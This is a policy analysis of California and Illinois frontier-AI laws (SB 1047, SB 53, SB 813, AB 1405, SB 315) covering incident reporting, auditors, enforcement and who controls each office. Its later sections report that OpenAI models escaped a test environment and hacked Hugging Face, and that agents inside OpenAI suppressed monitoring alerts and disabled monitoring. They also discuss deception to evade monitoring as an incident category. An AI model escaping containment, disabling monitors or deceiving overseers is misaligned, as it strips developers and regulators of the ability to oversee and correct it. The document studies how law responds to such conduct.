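The bill went onto a suspense file again on 7 August, this time in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The committee passed it 11–3 on 15 August with the amendments that removed the Division, and the new text appeared four days later. In both houses, the Division's position weakened when the bill came off the suspense file. The timing fits the sponsors' explanation about overhead but does not prove that cost was the deciding reason.

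MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, written the following week, called the loss of the new body the biggest change. The table compares the July version of the bill with the enrolled text, the final wording that both houses sent to the Governor (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), to show where the new body's work went.

| Task | July version | Bill as passed |
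|---|---|---|
| Update the compute thresholds | Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Write safety guidance | Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Set standards for audits | Division, as guidance | Government Operations Agency, as binding regulations, with the board's approval |
| Receive compliance statements and incident reports | Division | Attorney General |
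| Review compliance statements yearly and publish findings | Division | Nobody |
| Publish anonymised incident reports | Division | Nobody |
| Advise the Governor on AI emergencies | A committee appointed by the Division | Nobody |
| Advise on open-source AI | A committee appointed by the Division | Nobody, though the board kept an open-source seat |
| Draft model jury instructions | Division | Nobody |

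Losing the jury instructions probably mattered least, because the enrolled text listed the factors relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety protocol compared with those of similar developers. The Division's draft instructions would have had to address mostly the same factors.

The loss of the unpublished incident reports was more serious, because under the enrolled text they went to the Attorney General, who had no duty to pass a warning on to other developers.

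The state's power over auditors grew. The agency had to issue binding audit regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whereas the Division could only have offered advice. An auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke these regulations risked a civil penalty. Audits would also have started in 2026, two years earlier than under the July text, so the first ones could have taken place before the agency had written any rules for them.

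The agency's safety guidance was due by the same date. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes it as voluntary, which is fair because developers only had to "consider" it. Both the guidance and the audit rules had to be at least consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, a federal office. California would therefore have had less freedom to make its own policy than the Division would have had.

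The enrolled text also dropped the fees and the special fund without replacing them. CalCompute would have begun only if the Legislature funded it, but the agency's three duties had no such condition. An agency that has to revise compute thresholds and audit rules every year needs staff who understand both. The amendments removed the office where those people would have worked but kept a good part of its work.

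### A larger board with a veto

The Board of Frontier Models remained after the Division it had been created to supervise was removed. Its new job was to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. If the Board rejected a new compute threshold in the first year, the original threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have stayed in force.

The board grew from five members to nine. The Governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation. The open-source and industry seats stayed, and the board gained one specialist each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. The June board had reserved no seats for specialists in the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. The Speaker would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members of its choosing.

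The enrolled text also barred members from having a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so the industry seat could not have gone to someone who held shares in a covered developer. Members could not serve more than eight years in a row. They were not to take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed a member could dismiss that member at any time, so a governor could have replaced an appointee over a vote. The Governor still appointed five of the nine members.

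The answers to the five questions about control therefore changed less than the abolition of the Division might suggest. The Governor appoints the secretary who heads the agency that took over the rule-making, and could still appoint and dismiss the board's executive officer. The agency could make binding rules on thresholds and audits, but the board could block them. Penalties still depended on the Attorney General and the courts. The clearest difference was that developers no longer provided funding.

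### Publication instead of filing

Because there would be no Division to receive the safety protocols, the August amendments required developers to publish them. Calvin presented this new duty as a direct consequence of the Division's removal.

The developer could redact the protocol where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. It then had to publish the redacted protocol conspicuously and send it to the Attorney General, who could ask to see the original. The same rules applied to the yearly audit report. The developer had to keep unredacted copies of both for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

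The imaginary company in the previous section changed one of its tests on 6 March. The July text would have required it to submit an updated protocol to the Division by 20 March. Under the enrolled text, it would have had to publish a new redacted version by 5 April, but only if the change was material.

Publication would have let researchers, journalists and rival developers read the protocols, and some of them would have understood the technical details better than a small state office. They could have compared different companies' promises and noticed if a company had published nothing. An underfunded or timid regulator could not have kept a weak protocol out of public view.

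But outside readers would have seen only what the developer chose to leave in, and no official had a duty to read any of the protocols. Developers would most likely have removed passages about weapons and cyberattacks, the bill's main concern, because they could plausibly cite public safety. The Division would have received those passages automatically, but the Attorney General had to ask for them, and so needed some reason to suspect that they mattered.

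Calvin responded that the auditors would help check that companies used redactions properly. The auditors had a right to see the unredacted documents. But the developer chose and paid the auditor, and could also redact the published audit report on the same limited grounds. Readers outside the company still had to rely on the Attorney General as the only real check on redactions.

The amendments also weakened enforcement. The yearly certification became a "statement of compliance", no longer made under penalty of perjury. A developer that breached its safety duties faced a civil penalty only if the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. If the same imaginary company had reported the theft of its model weights a week late, it could have been fined up to $20 million under the July text. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General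 would first have had to show that the late report itself caused such harm or posed such a risk. Otherwise the Attorney General could have sought a court order but not a fine. This change probably reduced the pressure on developers more than the loss of the Division did.

### Passage and veto

Removing the Division did not win over the Chamber of Commerce. On 23 August, CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) promoted an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors that predicted large parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state. The article's main complaint was uncertainty about liability, which the amendments had narrowed but not removed.

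The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to BillSponsor. In May, only one senator had voted against a version that included the Division. Removing the Division may have saved some votes, but it clearly did not restore the near-unanimous support the bill had in May.

Some reference sources describe the wrong version of the bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Creation of Frontier Model Division under Department of Technology* (2024) wrongly states that the bill adopted on 28 August established the Division in the Department of Technology. The Assembly had moved the Division out of the department in June and deleted it in August. The tracker's February and May entries have nearly the same description, so someone probably copied it forward without checking the new text. The tracker also lists the measure's current status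 as "adopted", although the bill never became law.

Other records can mislead a hurried reader in the same way. The CalMatters page reproduces summaries of several versions, and the older ones include the Division. Even the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis for its 2 July hearing placed the Division in the Department of Technology in its introduction but in the Government Operations Agency further down. The enrolled text does not contain the words "Frontier Model Division".

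Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, six weeks after the Division was removed from it. The version he vetoed relied on an existing agency, an approving board and the Attorney General, so the veto was not a decision about whether California should have a Frontier Model Division.

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to draw up a framework for regulating these models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. Wiener tried again with that bill the year after the veto.

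## California's SB 53: duties divided among existing departments

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

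SB 53 divides duties among four existing state bodies instead of setting up a regulator, and it puts none of them in charge of oversight as a whole. The Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response, receives incident reports. The Department of Technology advises the Legislature on which models and companies the law should cover, and the Attorney General sues large developers who break it. The Government Operations Agency hosts a temporary group to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Wiener had also wanted in SB 1047.

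### What developers have to do

The duties are lighter than SB 1047's. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, outside testing and the dangers of models that the company uses internally. The act sets no standard for any of them, so a company can limit its obligations by promising less in its framework.

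Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The act does not require developers to sign a certification, pay a fee or hire an auditor. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act does not expressly give any department the right to see it.

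A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

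### The Office of Emergency Services

One of the two kinds of document OES receives is the report of a "critical safety incident", which a frontier developer must send within 15 days of discovering the incident. SB 1047 would have required a report to its Division within 72 hours. The report gives the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. OES must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

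If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Some summaries, including the National Law Review's, imply that this notice must go to OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped make a bioweapon, and thought law enforcement could respond faster than OES. The developer would still have 15 days to report the incident to OES, so OES might first hear of the danger from the police.

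The other document is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its own models. These summaries matter because transparency reports cover only released models, and the committee thought the most serious risks might emerge well before release. Developers send the summaries to OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell OES about in writing. OES must restrict access to staff who need to know. The act does not require OES to evaluate or respond to the summaries.

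Both kinds of document are exempt from the California Public Records Act. OES may forward incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The act does not mention forwarding them to other developers. From 1 January 2027, OES must send the Governor and Legislature an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If a company reports a dangerous flaw in mid-January 2027, its competitors may not learn of it through the state until 2028, and then only in general terms.

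The act gives OES no power to inspect a company, demand more documents or order it to fix anything.

### The Department of Technology

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify this. The Assembly committee expected that the department might propose tests based on a model's abilities instead of on compute or revenue.

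The compute threshold is an obvious problem for the first report to address. Developers do not have to publish transparency reports or report incidents for models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, and the committee warned that dangerous models may need less compute as training becomes more efficient. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below that threshold, according to Jared Kaplan's disclosure, described earlier in connection with SB 1047. The department can recommend a lower threshold or a different test, but the Legislature would have to pass another bill to change the law.

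### The Attorney General

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the act's safety provisions. A court can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for any of these:

- failing to publish or send a required document;
- failing to report an incident;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework, unless it spoke reasonably and in good faith;
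- breaking its own framework.

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

Under SB 53, the imaginary company that reported its stolen model weights a week late would probably not have to report the theft, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If it did have to report, it could pay at most $1 million for the delay, compared with $20 million under the July text of SB 1047.

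The Attorney General also receives reports from whistleblowers. The act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. They can sue an employer that retaliates. From 2027 the Attorney General must produce an anonymised summary of whistleblowers' reports each year.

This split could leave each office with only part of the evidence for a case. OES would know that a company had filed no report, but might not know that an incident had occurred, even if an engineer had told the Attorney General about it. The act allows the two offices to share their information but does not require them to.

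### The Government Operations Agency

The agency hosts a 14-member consortium that must design CalCompute, estimate its cost and recommend who should run it, preferably within the University of California. This task has little to do with policing developers. The agency's secretary appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technology experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. Members are unpaid.

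The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the consortium dissolves once the agency submits it. These provisions take effect only if the Legislature funds them.

### Room for federal standards

The act would let the federal government take over part of OES's job. OES may adopt a regulation accepting a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard declares this to OES. Meeting that standard then counts as meeting California's rules, and failing to meet it violates California law.

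The federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so OES could stop receiving incident reports from companies that choose it. Voluntary federal guidance could also become binding under California law for a company that declares it will comply by following that guidance. OES must withdraw its approval if the federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

The Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this fits the act's purposes. The act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. It also bars cities and counties from enforcing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers if they adopted those rules in 2025 or later.

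### How the duties moved during drafting

SB 53 started as a smaller bill about CalCompute and whistleblowers. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that added the transparency duties, based on recommendations from Newsom's working group.

That version gave nearly every duty to the Attorney General. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis for its 16 July hearing, the Attorney General would have received and reviewed incident reports, brought lawsuits, and had the power to update the definition of "large developer" by regulation every year. The regulations could not have covered companies with fewer resources or those well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General decided that such companies might pose a substantial catastrophic risk, he or she would have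 made a proposal to the Legislature. The committee's amendments added the 24-hour rule, annual summaries of incidents and, from 2030, compulsory independent audits.

The amendments of 5 September broke up this arrangement. They moved the incident reports to OES and replaced the power to redefine the law's scope with a duty for the Department of Technology to give advice. They also removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

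The committee's September analysis said the bill was narrowed in response to opponents' concerns, but did not explain the choice of OES. One plausible reason is that OES already oversaw the state's cybersecurity centre. Developers may also be more candid with an office that cannot sue them, although OES can pass their reports to one that can.

Anthropic supported the bill, but some business groups still wanted changes. In a joint letter quoted in a floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that OES would have to take serious steps to keep them from criminals and foreign adversaries. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, which the final law does not provide.

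### What the work costs

In August, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported cost estimates for the July version. The September floor analysis gave rougher figures for the final text. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) listed what the Governor's budget proposed for OES and the Attorney General's Department of Justice from July 2026.

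| Department | Estimate for July 2025 text | Estimate for final text | Proposed 2026–27 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million at first, then $2 million a year; eight posts | At least the low hundreds of thousands if it hires enforcement staff | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year; eight posts |
| Office of Emergency Services | No role | Possibly low millions a year | $618,000 a year; two posts |
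| Department of Technology | No role | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year | Not on this agenda |
| Government Operations Agency | $2.5 million in total for CalCompute planning | $2.5 million in total | Not on this agenda |

The Department of Justice asked for eight posts when it was going to receive the incident reports and write regulations, and it still asked for eight after losing both tasks. Dividing the duties therefore added a small team at OES without shrinking the one at Justice. The two departments' continuing costs come to about $2.7 million a year, compared with $2 million for the July version. The Department of Technology had expected to need much more for an early version of SB 1047, at 26 posts and more than $9 million a year, though that estimate also included work on CalCompute.

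The OES request was much lower than the floor analysis had suggested. Its two posts, in an office of about 1,900, were for setting up the channels for incident reports and risk summaries. The administration told budget staff that late amendments had kept OES's costs out of the earlier fiscal estimates, although the floor analysis did include a rough estimate. Staff recommended leaving both requests open for now.

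### The first year

Cal OES gave the job of receiving incident reports and risk summaries to its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The centre's web page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for submitting them.

Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many OES has received. The first annual report may include the number. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of reports that agencies owe, lists the annual report as due by 1 January 2027 and showed no filing as of August 2026.

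The Legislature has some reason to read that report critically. Since 2019, OES has spent $456.6 million on a new emergency call system that it originally expected to cost $132 million over five years. It paused the project in late 2024 after reports of outages and lost or misrouted calls, and now expects to finish in 2030. Budget committee staff complained that OES's earlier updates had left out or understated significant problems. The call system is a far bigger project than an AI reporting portal, but in both cases legislators depend on OES to tell them what is going wrong.

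The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been more visible. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report based on a Reuters interview, describes an in-house programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation. Bonta does not seem worried about overlap with other offices. "The more regulators, the better," he told a conference in September, as quoted in TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*.

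Attorney General Bonta's largest AI case concerns a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. He opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described it as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents.

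On 16 November he sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither that article nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

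Bonta could seek stronger remedies under older laws. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, whereas SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. He might also have had a case under SB 53 if OpenAI broke its published framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because neither violation requires a reportable incident. The act leaves other laws in force, so he did not have to choose between SB 53 and the older laws.

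In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examined how California should implement SB 53. They defended the law's basic approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check the claims. But they concluded that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also identified choices that will shape the system for years, such as how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

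The study supports the law, and some of its contributors had close ties to it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the state working group that proposed "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has since joined OES. The study's call for more checking is more persuasive because it comes from supporters. As passed, SB 53 did not require audits or require any official to test a company's claims, so verification was mostly left to the Attorney General, who usually needs a reason to investigate. California added two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

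### Why most agent incidents fall outside the definition

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. SB 53 probably did not require a report to OES for most incidents of this kind. A comparison with the July text shows that this is largely because of the September 2025 amendments.

| Type of incident | July 2025 text | Final law |
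|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without authorisation | Always counts | Counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Counts if it causes harm | Same, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
| Developer loses control of a model | Counts if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |
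| Model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Counts unless it happens in a test designed to provoke this | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

The Hugging Face attack was a loss of control, but TheWrap reported that it did no serious damage, and nobody seems to have been hurt. The harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. The attack might have counted under the July text if Hugging Face had lost money in it, because that version set no minimum for property damage.

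The same reasoning excludes milder cases, such as an agent misusing a government website without injuring anyone. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Deception is the only category that does not require actual harm, so it has the best chance of covering misbehaving agents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) left it out when describing the law's high bar for reporting. The deception category might apply to another case in the lawsuit, in which agents working inside OpenAI suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. This apparently happened in ordinary internal use, so the exception for tests would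 not apply. But OpenAI could argue that switching off a monitor is different from deceiving the people who run it, or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It is similarly unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would count as deception, because a model can break out through a software flaw without deceiving anyone.

The developer is the first to judge all these points. If it decides an event does not qualify, OES may never learn of it unless a member of the public reports it or the company discloses it anyway, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack. The compute threshold excludes further cases, since an incident counts only if it involves a frontier model. The Department of Technology's annual review may not help, because under the act the department advises on which models and developers to cover, not on what counts as an incident.

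On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered OES and the Government Operations Agency to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations he released in November include wider incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### Who controls each department

| Question | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Technology | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency |
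|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | Governor, with Senate confirmation; can dismiss at will | Governor, with Senate confirmation; can dismiss at will | Voters elect; removal by recall or impeachment | Governor, with Senate confirmation; can dismiss at will |
| Who pays for the SB 53 work? | State General Fund | State General Fund | State General Fund | State General Fund, if the Legislature agrees |
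| Can it make binding rules under SB 53? | Only to accept a federal reporting standard | No | No | No |
| Can it punish? | No | No | Can ask a court for a fine | No |
| Who can overrule it? | Governor; courts and the Office of Administrative Law, on regulations | Governor and the agency secretary; the Legislature can ignore its advice | Courts decide its cases | Governor; the Legislature can ignore the consortium's plan |

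Developers pay nothing towards this work, so all four departments compete with other state programs for money. The Legislature can also change or repeal any of their duties.

The Governor has considerable influence over three of the four. His September order showed that he can give them new AI work without waiting for the Legislature, and he can replace their heads. In March 2026, OES had only an acting director, Christina Curry. He cannot dismiss the Attorney General, the only one of the four who can take a developer to court under the act. But a governor could make the Attorney General's job harder through OES, which decides whether to pass the incident reports on to the Attorney General.

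## Private auditors under state supervision in California and Illinois

SB 53 requires developers to publish safety promises, but it gives no official a duty to check whether developers keep them. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws that use private auditors for some of this checking. California will decide who is qualified to audit AI, but it does not require developers to hire an auditor. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire one every year from 2028, and lets them choose the auditor.

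Under this arrangement, a private auditor examines the developer and a public body supervises the auditor. The state then needs enough experts to judge a few auditors instead of every model. Financial auditing works similarly. Companies pay accounting firms to check their books, and a state board licenses the accountants. Unlike a self-regulatory organisation, such as the proposed industry-run federal watchdog for AI, AI auditors cannot make rules for developers or punish them.

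### Why California began with the auditors

California legislators had tried to require audits before, but they dropped SB 1047's accreditation scheme in 2024, then removed compulsory audits from SB 53 and from bills on health-care algorithms and companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, quoted a possible explanation from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups. These groups had argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and how.

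Legislators hesitate to require audits while so few auditors are qualified, and firms have little reason to become qualified until the law requires them. California addressed the supply of auditors first.

SB 813 began as a very different bill. The March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers would have gained immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, which would have given them a strong reason to get certified but also to look for a lenient certifier.

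Later versions of the bill proposed a new public body, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission. By June 2026, the bill gave the commission seven members, five of them appointed by the Governor, and placed it in the state's new Business and Consumer Services Agency. The commission would have written minimum standards for complying with state law and "advanced" standards for developers who wanted to show that they did more. Encode, an AI policy group, wanted the Legislature to appoint some of the members, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to reduce the Governor's appointments by two. The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI.

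The final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency instead of a commission, and it has no two-tier standards. The last version of SB 1047 would also have given this agency the Frontier Model Division's rule-making. To address the Chamber's point about expertise, the law requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate passed an earlier version with the commission 31–7 and the final text 37–0.

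### SB 813: approval for expert auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements for an "independent verification organization", an auditor it recognises as expert in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. Individuals, partnerships, universities, non-profits and companies can apply.

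Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency therefore does not have to design its own tests for risks such as bioweapons, but its staff will have to judge whether an applicant's tests are good. The staff must also consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts and can manage conflicts of interest.

The law lets an organisation charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The organisation must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and it must be free to reach its own conclusions.

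The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending an approval. It must take into account:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- false statements in applications, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate records;
- conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

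The last item matters because an auditor with deep access to a frontier model could be an easier target for thieves than the developer.

Each approved organisation must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its approval. The report covers the organisation's methods and any changes to its funding, governance or application. It does not have to include findings about any developer, so officials might not learn from these reports whether an auditor had found a dangerous model.

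SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations. A developer might hire one to reassure customers or to prepare for a lawsuit. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. That incentive is much weaker than the immunity in the 2025 version.

### AB 1405: a register of auditors

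AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering. To register, auditors must give the agency specified information and pay an annual fee, whereas under SB 813 they must convince the agency of their expertise.

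Members of the public can report misconduct through the register's website. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register, and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Once registration becomes compulsory, auditors who lose it will no longer be able to do this work.

Registered auditors may not conduct an audit if they have a financial, business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Neither waiting period appears in the digest of the final law, so an auditor could apparently finish a favourable report and immediately apply for a job at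 the company.

Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. If the agency determines that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the board, which must investigate and report back. If the big accounting firms move into AI auditing, the agency and the board will share responsibility for disciplining them.

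### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

The act mostly follows SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty starts a year later. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report must contain, among other things:

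- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act;
- any material departures from the act, the reasons for them, and recommendations where they apply;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible;
- the audit's methods and the information reviewed;
- the names of the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they have;
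- the lead auditor's signature.

The Illinois Attorney General may see the audit reports, as may the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Developers must publish a high-level summary for the public. The emergency agency also receives regular summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to both offices within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

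Only the Illinois Attorney General can sue a company over a bad audit. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Suppose a company promises in its published framework to have outsiders test every new model, then releases one in 2028 without the test. The auditor would have to report the omission and the company's explanation, and the Attorney General could sue based on that report. In California, the Attorney General might never learn about the missing test unless a whistleblower reported it.

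The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the law, which mainly requires developers to write and follow a framework. A developer with an unambitious framework could therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model. California's expert auditors are supposed to assess the danger, but only when a developer invites them.

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial accounting, that phrase refers to detailed professional rules developed over decades. If the Chamber is right about the state of AI auditing, the first Illinois auditors will have to work out much of the standard themselves. They could borrow California's criteria, which are due in 2027.

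| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor check? | Risks of an AI system | Compliance with state law | Compliance with the act |
| Must developers hire one? | No | No | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |
| How does an auditor qualify? | State approval of its expertise | State registration | Developer hires an independent third party |
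| What can officials see? | Yearly report on the auditor's own methods and funding | Registration details and complaints about auditors | Full audit reports |

TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because other states were designing their own schemes, including a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. To limit duplication, the final law requires the agency to follow existing auditing standards as far as practicable, and to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements if they also satisfy California's. A company might be able to use one audit in both Illinois and California.

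### The September order

Nine days after signing the two California laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them faster. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that worked to defeat security protocols. The agency must now publish its criteria for expert auditors by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

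Newsom could do this alone because the statutes set only deadlines for the agency's work. But the ban on unregistered auditors starts on 1 January 2029, and only the Legislature can change that date.

The order also asked for advice on changing the law. The agency had to consider wider incident reporting and three new jobs for the expert auditors. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists these jobs as working inside developers' labs, verifying the safety documents that developers already have to produce, and regularly testing an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch".

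### The November recommendations

Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The agency had consulted the Office of Emergency Services (OES) and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI regulation.

The report's proposals would make California's voluntary scheme compulsory. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed auditors would turn these into tests and examine models throughout training, development and use. The auditors would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. SB 813 does not guarantee that officials would learn what auditors found.

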